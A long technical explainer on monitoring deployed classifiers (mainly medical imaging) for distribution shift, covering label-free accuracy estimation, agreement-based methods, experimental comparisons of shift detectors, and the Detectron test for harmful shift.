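This calculation is sensitive to sampling error in small batches. With 250 images, the standard error of the 62% agreement rate is about 3 percentage points. If the hospital observed 59% instead, it would estimate the first classifier's accuracy as 96% rather than 90%. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) calculates error rates from agreement rates in this way for classifiers of brain recordings, but uses them only as a starting point for a more refined estimate.

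### The general method

Steinhardt and Liang extend this to any number of classes k and to graded losses, such as the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The average loss is called the risk. Their main requirement is that the loss splits across the views:

L = A(x) − f₁(x₁, y) − f₂(x₂, y) − f₃(x₃, y)

A hospital could meet this requirement by training one network per view and adding the networks' scores before converting them to probabilities. A(x) is then a normalising term that can be computed without labels. A single network that mixes all three views in its hidden layers would not meet the requirement.

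Each view has a conditional risk matrix Mᵥ. Its entry in row i and column j is the average score that view v gives to class i when the true class is j. If the scores are plain yes-or-no predictions, this is the confusion matrix from black-box shift detection. With πⱼ for the share of class j, the risk is

R = E[A(x)] − Σⱼ πⱼ Σᵥ (Mᵥ)ⱼⱼ

The matrices and class shares are unknown, but they determine averages that the hospital can compute from unlabelled inputs. Let hᵥ be the list of k scores from view v. By conditional independence,

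E[hᵥ] = Mᵥπ

E[hᵥ hᵤᵀ] = Mᵥ diag(π) Mᵤᵀ for two different views v and u

E[h₁ ⊗ h₂ ⊗ h₃] at position (p, q, r) = Σⱼ πⱼ (M₁)ₚⱼ (M₂)_qⱼ (M₃)ᵣⱼ

For ten classes, the last equation expresses a 10 × 10 × 10 table of averages as a sum of ten simple tables, one per class. Tensor decomposition finds these simple tables, which give the matrices and class shares.

The decomposition does not show which simple table belongs to which class. In the binary example, accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give the same agreement rates as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. Steinhardt and Liang choose the matching that gives the lowest risk, which is correct if the classifier's scores line up with the true classes on average. If all the labels were reversed, the method would therefore report a perfect classifier. It avoids the impossibility argument by assuming that this reversal does not happen.

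Two views are not enough to determine the accuracies. With only the first two classifiers, the hospital knows that b₁b₂ = 0.48, which fits accuracies of 90% and 80% but also 98% and 75%. In this simple case it can still conclude that both accuracies are at least 74%, because neither b₁ nor b₂ can exceed 1. In general, a two-way table of averages can be factorised in many ways. The three-way table has only one factorisation, apart from the order of the classes, if every view distinguishes all the classes. Steinhardt and Liang leave open whether two views can give an upper bound on the risk.

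For an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the number of unlabelled inputs they need is

m = poly(k, 1/π_min, 1/λ, τ) × log(2/δ)/ε²

where "poly" stands for a polynomial. It grows with the number of classes, the rarity of the rarest class (π_min) and the average squared size of the scores (τ). It also grows as λ, the smallest singular value of the matrices Mᵥ, approaches zero, which happens when one view can barely tell two classes apart. In the binary example, λ is the smallest b, here 0.4. The bound does not depend on the number of pixels or on how the hospital trained the classifier. It shows what makes the problem hard, but its constants are too loose to tell a hospital how many images to collect.

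Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on handwritten digits, which they altered so that the assumption held. They built each image from three different examples of the same digit, taking every third pixel from each. They simulated a shift by dimming pixels according to their distance from the centre, with a strength from 0 to 10. They trained a model on 10,000 images at strength 0 and estimated its risk on 10,000 unlabelled images at each strength. In their plots, the estimates stay close to the true risk throughout.

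They also used the estimated risk to retrain the model without labels. Under mild dimming, the retrained model did worse than the original. Under strong dimming, it did nearly as well as a model trained on the shifted distribution. Starting from only 300 labelled images made the results more variable. These experiments confirm that the method works when the views are independent, but they provide no evidence that views of real data are independent.

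### When two views share a cause of error

Suppose two classifiers read different parts of an X-ray, and a third reads blood tests. At first, the image classifiers are each 90% accurate, the blood classifier is 80% accurate, and their errors are independent. Then a new scanner underexposes 10% of images, and both image classifiers get all of those wrong, so the true accuracy of each falls to 81%.

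The image classifiers now agree on 10% of images because both are wrong, and on 82% of the rest, for a total of 83.8%. Each agrees with the blood classifier 68.6% of the time. The calculation gives

b₁² = 0.676 × 0.372 / 0.372 = 0.676

so b₁ = 0.82 and the estimated accuracy is 91%. The true accuracy has fallen by 9 points while the estimate has risen by 1. The estimate for the blood classifier drops from 80% to 73%, although nothing about it has changed.

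A fourth classifier can expose some of these failures. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) solves for the accuracies using every group of three classifiers and checks whether the answers match. If the hospital added a second independent classifier based on patient records, the groups with only one image classifier would give its correct accuracy, 81%, which would conflict with the 91% estimate and reveal the problem. But if all four classifiers read the X-ray and all failed on the underexposed images, every group would give 91% and the check would pass.

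Steinhardt and Liang offer a partial remedy. They introduce a mediating variable z, which is finer than the label and determines it, and require the views to be independent given z instead of given the label. Their example is the digit 4, which people write in several ways. In the hospital, z would combine disease and exposure, giving four values instead of two. Each view must then produce enough scores to distinguish all four values. This condition fails because blood tests contain no information about exposure. The hospital would also need to know which label each of the four recovered groups belongs to.

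Other papers relax the assumption of independence in similar ways. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (2014) suggests allowing some inputs to be harder than others for every classifier. *Unsupervised Ensemble Learning with Dependent Classifiers* (2015) sorts classifiers into groups that share a hidden variable and assumes independence only between groups. In that model, the two image classifiers would count as one source.

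Most feature views in a shift monitor are far from conditionally independent. A thumbnail, an encoding and a predicted probability all come from the same image, so a blurred image affects all three. Even an X-ray and a blood test depend on the severity of the disease as well as the diagnosis, so mild pneumonia may be hard to detect in both. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework.

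### Agreement between separately trained networks

Later methods let the networks see the whole input and rely on an observed regularity instead of independence. For two classes, the accuracy of a classifier f is related to its agreement with another classifier h by

accuracy of f − agreement = error rate of h − 2 × rate at which both are wrong

This is a special case of an identity in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021). Agreement equals accuracy if f shares exactly half of h's errors, and exceeds accuracy if f shares more. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) reports that networks with the same design but different random starting points agree on ordinary test data about as often as they are right. This match is not guaranteed to hold after a shift.

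Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more robust pattern. They plotted the agreement of many pairs of networks on shifted data against their agreement on ordinary data, after applying Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution function, to both. On many datasets the points lay on a straight line. When they did, accuracy on shifted data followed nearly the same line. The hospital could use this as follows:

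1. Train several networks, or save one network at several stages of its training.
2. Measure how often each pair agrees on the reference set and on the deployment batch.
3. Fit a line to the transformed agreement rates.
4. Apply the line to each network's accuracy on the reference set.

For CIFAR-10.1, the newer set of test photographs, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. If a network has 95% accuracy on the original photographs, Φ⁻¹(0.95) = 1.645. The line maps this value to 1.205, which corresponds to 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to true accuracies gives 87.9%.

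A refined version, which also uses each network's own agreement with the others, had an average error of 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points on eight datasets where the pattern held. The average error was about 5 points on two datasets where the pattern did not hold: tissue slides from different hospitals and photographs from wildlife cameras. An estimate by Garg and colleagues, based on the classifier's confidence, was off by about 12 points on both. A poor fit of the line can indicate that the pattern does not hold. The line explained at least 97% of the variation in agreement on the six datasets with a strong pattern that Baek and colleagues examined most closely, but only 23% on the tissue slides and 42% on the wildlife photographs.

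However, a good fit does not guarantee a good estimate. For random forests, linear models and other classifiers, agreement often also lay on a line, but with a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line. Detecting this mismatch requires labels. Baek and colleagues do not prove that neural networks always avoid it, and do not claim that the pattern is universal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the method to large pretrained models and identifies a question-answering dataset, SearchQA, as another case where accuracy does not follow a line.

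### When shared errors defeat agreement

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting accuracy without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. It scored each method on how well it ranked the models, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for the right order. The agreement method scored 0.99 on photographs with artificial corruption and 0.85 on CIFAR-10.1. It scored −0.64 on the tissue slides and −0.53 on chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset, so a hospital that used it to choose a model in either of those cases would tend to pick one of the worst.

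The chest X-ray test included only women who were ill, a subgroup on which models often do badly. Yu and colleagues attribute such failures to spurious correlations, shortcuts that hold in the training data but not in the subgroup. In a dataset of faces, for example, most blond people are women, so models confidently label blond men as not blond. Models that learn the same shortcut make the same mistakes, as the two image classifiers did on underexposed images. When Yu and colleagues tested the agreement method within single categories of another dataset, where there was no such shortcut, it scored between 0.68 and 0.92.

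Even separately built language models often make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement may therefore become a less reliable sign of accuracy as models improve.

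Two studies found the same problem in specific tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents that sorted 82,332 cases by urgency were both wrong on 13.4% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 3.8%. The agents agreed in 57% of the cases that the combined system got wrong, so a monitor that looked for disagreement would have missed most of these errors.

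Some later detectors deliberately train networks to disagree, and others use evidence from outside the classifier. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that estimates based only on the classifier's own behaviour become unreliable under shift, and adds guidance from a large general-purpose model. But an outside model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the classifier's. Kim and colleagues found that using one language model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key contained some of the same mistakes.

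They recommend checking such estimates against true labels. With a random sample of 250 labelled deployment images, an accuracy estimate of 85% would typically have a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, whatever kind of shift had occurred.

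## Controlled experiments on which views reveal which shifts

Labelling 250 images takes a radiologist's time, so a hospital would rather do it only after a test on unlabelled images has raised an alarm. The proofs in earlier sections show that some views can never reveal some shifts, but they don't show how often a view reveals the shifts it can detect. Researchers measure this by imposing a shift themselves and counting how often the test raises an alarm.

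### The common design

Most of these experiments follow the same steps:

1. Take images that the classifier has not trained on and split them into two pools.
2. Draw a reference set at random from one pool.
3. Draw a deployment batch from the other pool in a way that imposes the shift.
4. Run each test on the two sets and record whether it raises an alarm.
5. Repeat with new draws. The share of repetitions with an alarm is the detection rate, which estimates the test's power.
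6. Do the same without the shift to estimate the false-alarm rate.

Researchers can impose a shift by altering the images, for example by adding noise, which gives them full control over the size of the change. They can also sample real images unevenly, for example by taking 80% of a batch from one scanner instead of 40%. This avoids artificial images but works only for attributes that the dataset records.

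The number of repetitions limits the precision of the results. With 200 repetitions, a detection rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. With five, the rate for a single setting can only be a multiple of 20%, so only averages over many settings mean much.

### Digits and small photographs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton ran the best-known early comparison in *Failing Loudly*, using handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They trained a ten-class classifier on each dataset, then altered the test images with noise, rotations and zooms, or adversarial changes (tiny alterations calculated to make the classifier fail). In other trials they removed images of one class or combined several changes. Most alterations affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, and they repeated each setting on five random splits.

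The experiments compared the raw pixels with several shorter descriptions of each image. These included 32-number encodings from autoencoders, some trained and some with random weights, and the classifier's outputs, either as probabilities or as the predicted class alone. The table gives detection rates averaged over all shifts and both datasets. The kernel tests stop at 1,000 images because larger samples would take too much computation.

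| View | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | KS | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder | KS | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels | KS | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Predicted class alone | Chi-squared (compares class counts) | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| All pixels | Classifier two-sample test | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Untrained autoencoder | MMD | 43% | 61% | – |
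| Raw pixels | MMD | 28% | 55% | – |
| Class probabilities | MMD | 35% | 50% | – |

Black-box shift detection (BBSD), which applies KS tests to the class probabilities, had the highest detection rate at every batch size of 20 images or more. Rabanser and colleagues found this surprising, because the theory behind BBSD covers only label shift and most of their shifts were of other kinds. A likely explanation is that a rotated or noisy digit makes the classifier less confident, which changes the probabilities even if the mix of digits stays the same. The predicted class alone does not capture this change in confidence, and its detection rate was much lower. BBSD also needs a Bonferroni correction for only ten values, compared with 32 for the encodings. With MMD in place of the KS tests, the class probabilities did worse than the autoencoder, so the advantage of BBSD depends on the test as well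 as the view.

Removing images of one class is a label shift, which BBSD was designed to detect, but it did so in only 40% of trials with 1,000 images and 70% with 10,000. The KS threshold explains most of these misses. Each class makes up about 10% of the data, so removing a tenth of one class lowers its share by 0.9 percentage points, removing half lowers it by 4.7, and removing all of it lowers it by 10. With 10,000 images on each side and a correction for ten classes, the threshold is about 2.4 points. Even a nearly perfect classifier should therefore detect only the larger two of the three changes, which is close to the observed 70%.

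The averages combine very different detection rates for different shifts. BBSD detected the weakest noise in only 10% of trials with 10,000 images, but it detected the strongest rotations and zooms in 97% of trials with 1,000. Its detection rate also fell when fewer images were altered. With 1,000 images, it was 84% when the shift affected the whole batch and 54% when it affected a tenth. A different set of shifts would have given different averages, and perhaps a different best method.

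As a control, Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on the official training and test sets of MNIST, which were supposed to be a random split, and unexpectedly detected a shift. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and centred. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A shift detected in a dataset believed to have none may therefore be real.

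### Tables of records

The ranking was different for tabular data. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt imposed ten kinds of shift on their 21 datasets, with samples of 10 to 2,000 rows. KS tests on the input variables and the classifier two-sample test both did well on their own. The most accurate detector overall combined the KS tests on the inputs with BBSD, because each detected shifts that the other missed.

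Each dataset had its own cut-off, which was set before any monitoring. Random splits of the reference data were compared 100 times, and the cut-off was the p-value below which 5% of these comparisons fell. This recovers some of the power that a Bonferroni correction loses when tests are correlated. A hospital could do the same with its own reference images.

Their accuracy scores, however, are a poor guide to how many false alarms a hospital would get from single tests. The researchers ran each experiment five times, averaged the five p-values and counted a detection if the average was below the cut-off. Without a shift, five independent p-values average less than 0.05 only about once in 120,000 trials, whereas a single test gives a false alarm once in 20.

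### Retinal photographs

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens extended these comparisons to medical images in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*. They used 130,486 photographs of the retina from a Californian screening programme and monitored a classifier that graded diabetic eye disease. They created every shift by sampling the photographs unevenly. A shifted batch might contain only women, only patients with other eye diseases, only one ethnic group, or only images of the lowest acceptable quality.

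Koch and colleagues compared BBSD with a classifier two-sample test and an MMD test with a learned kernel. The last two had to train on images from both sources before testing. The learned kernel needed so much memory that they shrank its images from 512 to 96 pixels across, and they also ran the classifier test on the smaller images for a fair comparison. Each cell in the table gives the detection rates for test batches of 100 and 500 images, after training on 1,000 images per source.

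| Shift | Classifier test, 512 pixels | Classifier test, 96 pixels | Learned kernel, 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other eye diseases | 100%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 40%, 100% |
| Ethnicity | 84%, 93% | 78%, 89% | 35%, 100% |
| Image quality | 81%, 100% | 45%, 98% | 15%, 42% |
| Sex | 8%, 4% | 7%, 7% | 12%, 18% |

The classifier test did best overall. The learned kernel did far worse on image quality, even at equal resolution, but slightly better on ethnicity with 500 images. BBSD matched the classifier test on other eye diseases, which plausibly change the predicted grades. It had less power for most other shifts, but it needs no training images from the new source.

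These results conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose learned kernel beat the classifier test on ordinary photographs. Koch and colleagues suspect this is because engineers have much more experience training classifiers than kernels. The classifier's design also mattered. With 500 test images, a network of 50 layers found every shift in image quality, while one with four convolutional layers found 18% of them.

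The shift in sex, from 60% to 100% women, was the hardest to detect. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. Only the classifier test found this shift reliably, with a detection rate of 79%, and it needed 30,000 training images. A hospital that receives 250 images a week would need more than two years to collect that many.

All the methods detected a shift towards a small ethnic group more easily than a shift towards a large one. Latin American patients made up 69% of the training data, so a batch containing only them looks much like the reference set. Once trained on 2,000 images, the classifier test detected this shift almost every time, while BBSD and the learned kernel failed to detect it.

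### Outputs and encodings on three kinds of image

Roschewitz and colleagues ran the most informative comparison for choosing a view, using chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. They changed the share of patients with each diagnosis, the share of women and the mix of scanners. For the retinal photographs, they varied how many images came from each of three collections. They repeated each setting 200 times. The reference set contained 1,000 exams for mammograms and 1,000 images for retinal photographs.

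Each batch went through BBSD and through MMD tests on several encodings. The encodings came from these networks:

- a network with random weights
- the monitored classifier itself
- a network trained with labels on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs
- a network trained without labels on ImageNet
- a network trained without labels on the same kind of medical image
- for the retinal photographs only, RetFound, a large public model trained without labels on retinal images

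They reduced every encoding to 32 numbers before the MMD test.

BBSD was clearly better than the tests on encodings at detecting changes in prevalence. Even with 1,000 images, the tests on encodings found fewer than half of these changes on average. However, they were better at detecting changes in scanner and sex. With 250 mammography exams, BBSD found 25% of scanner shifts, while the tests on encodings found at least 80%, except with the random network. This gap is far too large to be due to chance over 200 repetitions.

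The choice of encoder mattered most for subtle shifts. When the share of women in one set of chest X-rays fell from 44% to 25%, both networks trained with labels missed the change even in large batches, but those trained without labels were much more sensitive. The network trained without labels on everyday photographs was sometimes better than the one trained on medical images, especially for subtle scanner shifts and small batches. A hospital could therefore download a general-purpose encoder instead of training its own.

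These results help explain why earlier experiments disagreed. Tests on the classifier's outputs did well in *Failing Loudly*, where many of the shifts made images harder to classify. They did badly here because a different scanner or a higher proportion of women changed the predictions very little. MMD did badly on retinal photographs when Koch and colleagues trained its kernel from scratch, but well when Roschewitz and colleagues gave it a good encoding.

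### Combining outputs with an encoding

A hospital does not know which kind of shift to expect, so Roschewitz and colleagues combined the two views in a dual detector. It takes one p-value per class from BBSD and one from the MMD test on an encoding learned without labels, then applies a Bonferroni correction. A pneumonia classifier with two classes gives three p-values, so the cut-off for each is 0.05/3 = 0.017. A breast density classifier with four classes gives five p-values, so the cut-off is 0.01.

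With 1,000 images, the dual detector found more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift on every dataset, which neither view achieved alone. For two-class problems, the cut-off could have been a less strict 0.025, because BBSD's two p-values are identical and count as one.

The dual detector's false-alarm rate was near 5%, except on mammograms, where BBSD raised it slightly. Roschewitz and colleagues attribute this to uneven class sizes, which can produce small differences between random batches. The KS threshold should already allow for such differences when images are independent, but images from the same exam are not, so their dependence is another possible cause.

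### Telling prevalence shift from covariate shift

The different strengths of the two views also give a clue to the kind of shift. After an alarm, the procedure is as follows:

1. Estimate the new class proportions from the classifier's outputs, assuming label shift.
2. Resample the reference set so that its classes have these proportions.
3. Compare the encodings of the resampled reference set with those of the batch. If the difference is no longer significant, report a prevalence shift.
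4. If the encodings still differ, a covariate shift is present. Check the outputs as well. If they differed before the resampling but not after it, report a mixed shift, and otherwise report a covariate shift alone.

To estimate the proportions, the method gives each class j an unknown weight wⱼ, the ratio of its new share to its old one. It looks for weights that satisfy, for every class i,

P_ref(i) = average over the batch of p(i|x) / Σ wⱼ p(j|x)

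where p(i|x) is the classifier's predicted probability of class i. Under label shift, and with accurate probabilities, the sum in the denominator is the density ratio of the image. Dividing by it turns an average over the batch into an average over the reference distribution. In the earlier example, where the share of flagged patients rises from 17% to 24%, the weight for pneumonia is 2. The rate of pneumonia has therefore doubled from 10% to 20%, the same answer as from the confusion matrix. The paper defines prevalence shift as leaving P(y|x) unchanged, but this calculation relies on the standard definition, in which P(x|y) is unchanged.

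The procedure identified prevalence shifts correctly 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It identified scanner shifts correctly 89% of the time on average with 500 images (250 exams for mammograms). Mixed shifts were harder to identify, at 85% overall with 1,000 images. These figures count a missed shift as an error, so they cannot exceed the detection rate. For mixed changes in sex and prevalence, the average was 97% on one set of chest X-rays and 75% on the other, so performance can vary even between datasets of the same kind of image.

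The procedure would report a prevalence shift every time in the example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, where covariate shift and label shift produce identical inputs. It works in these experiments because a different scanner changes the encoding in ways that no change in class proportions could.

If the batch is small, the MMD test in step 3 may miss a mild covariate shift that caused the original alarm in the outputs, and the procedure will attribute the alarm to a change in prevalence. The opposite mistake is possible in step 4. If a software update raises the predicted probability of cancer on many mammograms, the estimated prevalence will rise too. If the resampled outputs then resemble those of the batch, the procedure will report a mixed shift even though the rate of cancer has not changed.

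The procedure also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a change in patients, since both count as covariate shift. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding metadata to tell them apart.

### Which encoder, and which layer

Recent comparisons confirm that the choice of encoder strongly affects how large a shift appears. *HistoFID* (2026) compared six encoders on microscope images of tissue using the Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart the means and covariances of two sets of encodings are. The distance between two samples from the same source varied about thirtyfold across encoders, so the raw distances were not comparable. The paper therefore divided each encoder's distance between two image collections by its distance within one collection. For the same images, this ratio was 16 to 17 with three encoders and 7 to 8 with the other three.

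The training objective only partly explained the two groups, and differences in the variety of training images and the strength of augmentation also contributed. Augmentation alters the training images, for example by changing their colours, so that the network learns to ignore such changes. This makes a classifier more robust, but it can make its encoding a worse view for detecting colour changes.

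How well a shift can be detected also depends on which layer of the network the features come from. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs with 10,000 shifted ones at every layer of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image in patches through a series of blocks. The two groups separated best in the middle blocks, roughly the third to the seventh. Early blocks mostly encoded colours and textures that many datasets share, while late blocks mainly encoded what the classifier needed to name the object.

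The choice of layer can even determine which of two shifts appears larger. At the sixth block, photographs with mild artificial corruption had a cosine distance of 0.071 from the originals, about twice the 0.037 for paintings and sketches of the same kinds of object. At the last layer, the paintings and sketches were farther away, at 0.344, compared with 0.215 for the corrupted photographs. A monitor that used only the last layer would understate the corruption.

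Gabetni and colleagues also tested detectors that score one image at a time. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a random shifted image gets a higher score than a random ordinary one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Detectors that had seen no examples of the shift mostly scored between 54% and 59% on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original, and on computer-generated images. Scores based on the classifier's outputs were the weakest. Five other detectors learned from a mixture of ordinary and shifted images. Using the sixth block instead of the eleventh raised their AUROC by only 1 to 10 percentage points, and the best of them reached 97% even with the eleventh block.

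A shift that is hard to detect in single images may still be detectable in a batch. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 55% corresponds to a KS gap of about 0.07. That is above the 0.053 threshold for a batch of 1,000 images compared with 2,000 reference images, so a KS test on the scores would probably detect the shift.

Whole tables of data can also be encoded. In *TabMF* (2026), the distance between the best encoder's encodings of original and shifted tables had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the published loss of accuracy across nine prediction tasks. The strongest rival reached 0.85, but the paper says nine tasks are too few to rank the encoders.

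An encoding that has learned from a shift may be the best one for explaining that shift to people. Olson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Identification of Covariate Shift in Image Data*, asked 60 people to find out how a new set of face photographs differed from an old one. An interface showed them similar faces from both sets. It measured similarity with an ordinary ImageNet encoding for half the participants, and for the other half with an encoding from a network trained to estimate the density ratio between the sets. With the density-ratio encoding, 18 of 30 people noticed that glasses were more common in the new set, compared with 8 of 30 with the ImageNet encoding. Almost everyone noticed hats with either encoding, and very few noticed neckties.

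### Window size and delay

The medical experiments usually used batches of at least a hundred images, but a drone on a rescue mission cannot wait for that many. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* tested windows of 16, 32 and 64 aerial images with three free software tools. The classifiers trained on one collection of aerial scenes and then received images from two others. The smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84% on one of these two collections.

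On that shift, the Cramér-von Mises test in the Alibi-Detect tool had a consistently high detection rate, even with 16 images. The Hellinger distance, another measure of the gap between two distributions, had a low rate in small windows when run with NannyML. The same detector could also behave differently with another network or collection. The experiment counts alarms only on shifted windows, so it gives no false-alarm rates, and a high detection rate may partly reflect a looser threshold.

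The third tool, PyTorch-OOD, evaluates images one at a time. It took between 0.15 and 3.7 milliseconds per image, but its AUROC was only 71% to 77%. At a threshold that catches 95% of shifted images, its methods would also have flagged 83% to 88% of unshifted ones.

Computing time depended on the software as well as the statistical test. The KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML, and two more complex tests ran faster still because they used a graphics processor. These timings exclude the time needed to collect a full window of images. A hospital that produces 250 images a week would need almost two days to collect 64, so a few milliseconds of computing time would be irrelevant, but both delays could matter on a fast-moving drone.

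### What imposed shifts leave out

An experimenter can impose only shifts that the data or software allow. Uneven sampling can change the mix of scanners in a dataset, but it cannot produce images from a scanner that came into use after the dataset was collected. Koch and colleagues point out that image quality was the only technical factor they varied, although many changes in equipment or staff training could affect a photograph. The detection rates therefore apply to the shifts tested, and their average is not the probability of detecting the next shift in a hospital.

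A shift with a single name may combine several changes. The three retinal collections that Roschewitz and colleagues mixed came from India, France and the United States, and differed in patients as well as cameras. The aerial collections differed in location and in how the images were taken. A detector that finds such a shift every time may be responding to the patients or places rather than the equipment.

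Controls without a shift are usually cleaner than real data because experimenters draw both sets at random from pools that should have the same distribution. Batches of hospital data differ by season, by weekday and by which clinics are busy, so a 5% false-alarm rate in an experiment does not predict how many unwanted alarms hospital staff will get.

Experiments also cannot show how often real shifts occur, which affects how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose that one weekly batch in 50 contains a shift that matters, and that a test has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. Over 1,000 weeks, the hospital would get 16 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. If half of all batches contained such a shift, 94% of the alarms would be correct.

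## Controlled experiments on harmful and benign shift

Many of the shifts that a sensitive test detects don't affect the classifier's accuracy. Suppose the pneumonia classifier is 95% accurate on images from each of two scanners. If the share of images from the first scanner rises from 40% to 90%, a test on metadata will detect the change within a few dozen images. But the accuracy stays at 95%, so the shift is benign and staff gain nothing by investigating it.

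Under covariate shift, reweighting the reference errors by the density ratio w(x) shows when a shift does harm:

fall in accuracy = average over the reference set of (w(x) − 1) × error(x)

Here error(x) is 1 if the classifier is wrong about a reference image and 0 otherwise. Images it gets right contribute nothing, so accuracy falls only if the images it gets wrong become more common overall. A two-sample test also responds to changes among the images the classifier gets right, which are the majority if the classifier is accurate.

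Adding views causes more alarms about benign shifts. If each of five views has an independent 10% chance of a benign shift in a given month, at least one shifts in 41% of months. Bonferroni and the other rules for combining p-values do not prevent these alarms, because they limit the alarm rate only when nothing has shifted.

Three methods try to detect specifically harmful shifts, still without labels. They all look for predictions that match the classifier's on reference data but contradict them on the deployment batch. They create this disagreement by design, whereas the agreement methods described earlier relied on chance differences between separately trained networks.

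### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, introduced a test called Detectron. If other models can fit the training data as well as the classifier does and still give different answers on the new batch, then the training data do not settle the right answers there. The test works as follows:

1. Train a new model to predict the true labels of the training data and to contradict the deployed classifier on the batch.
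2. Stop the training early if the model's performance on separate reference data falls more than 5% below the classifier's.
3. Set aside the batch inputs on which the new model disagrees, and train another model on the rest. Continue for up to five models.
4. Record the share of the batch on which at least one model disagreed with the classifier.
5. Do the same for 100 reference batches of the same size.
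6. Raise an alarm if the share for the deployment batch is above the 95th percentile of the reference shares.

Write f for the classifier and g for the new model. Step 1 minimises

[ Σ_train ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ_batch ℓ′(g(x), f(x)) ] / (total number of inputs)

where ℓ is the usual log loss. The second loss, ℓ′, rewards disagreement. With N classes it is

ℓ′ = −[1/(N − 1)] Σ log g_c(x), summed over every class c except f(x)

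For a breast density classifier with four classes, if g assigns 70% to the class that f predicted and 10% to each of the others, ℓ′ is −ln 0.1 = 2.3. Its minimum is ln 3 = 1.1, when g assigns nothing to f's class and a third to each of the others. With two classes, minimising ℓ′ means predicting the label that f did not predict.

The weight λ is 1/(m + 1) for a batch of m inputs. If agreement on one training example earns a reward of 1, disagreement on all 50 inputs in a batch earns a total of 50/51. The new model should therefore never get a training example wrong to disagree on more of the batch.

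Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs that it used for training, which inflates the rate. The reference batches go through the same procedure, so the comparison remains fair. A classifier two-sample test has to hold back part of the batch, which leaves little data when there are only 10 examples. Ginsberg and colleagues prove a result for a version of Detectron with held-out data, although the practical test skips this split to gain power. If the two distributions are the same, each side is equally likely to have more disagreements among its n held-out inputs. Because ties are possible, the probability that the deployment side has more is at most 41% for n = 10, so a higher probability implies a covariate shift.

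A second version of Detectron averages the probabilities from the classifier and the new models for each input, then computes the entropy of the average as a measure of uncertainty. It compares the reference and deployment entropies with a KS test.

The experiments used three shifts known to lower accuracy: from CIFAR-10 to the newer CIFAR-10.1 photographs, between hospitals that supplied tissue slides (Camelyon17), and between hospitals that supplied heart disease records. Each table cell gives the detection rates with 10, 20 and 50 examples at the 5% level.

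| Method | CIFAR-10.1 | Tissue slides | Heart disease records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| Ordinary ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| BBSD | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
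| Learned kernel (MMD) | 24%, 10%, 5% | 42%, 62%, 69% | 9%, 12%, 27% |

Each rate comes from 100 batches, so its standard error can be as high as 5 percentage points. Detectron's advantage was largest on the tissue slides, where it nearly always detected the shift with 10 examples. On CIFAR-10.1, an ordinary ensemble, whose networks were not trained to disagree, did almost as well as Detectron with 10 or 20 examples but fell behind with 50. On the other two datasets, the best competing methods came much closer to Detectron with 50 examples than with 10. On the heart disease records, the classifier two-sample test matched Detectron at about 40 examples, and BBSD and the ordinary ensemble matched it at about 100. The competing methods based on learned kernels were designed for samples of hundreds of examples.

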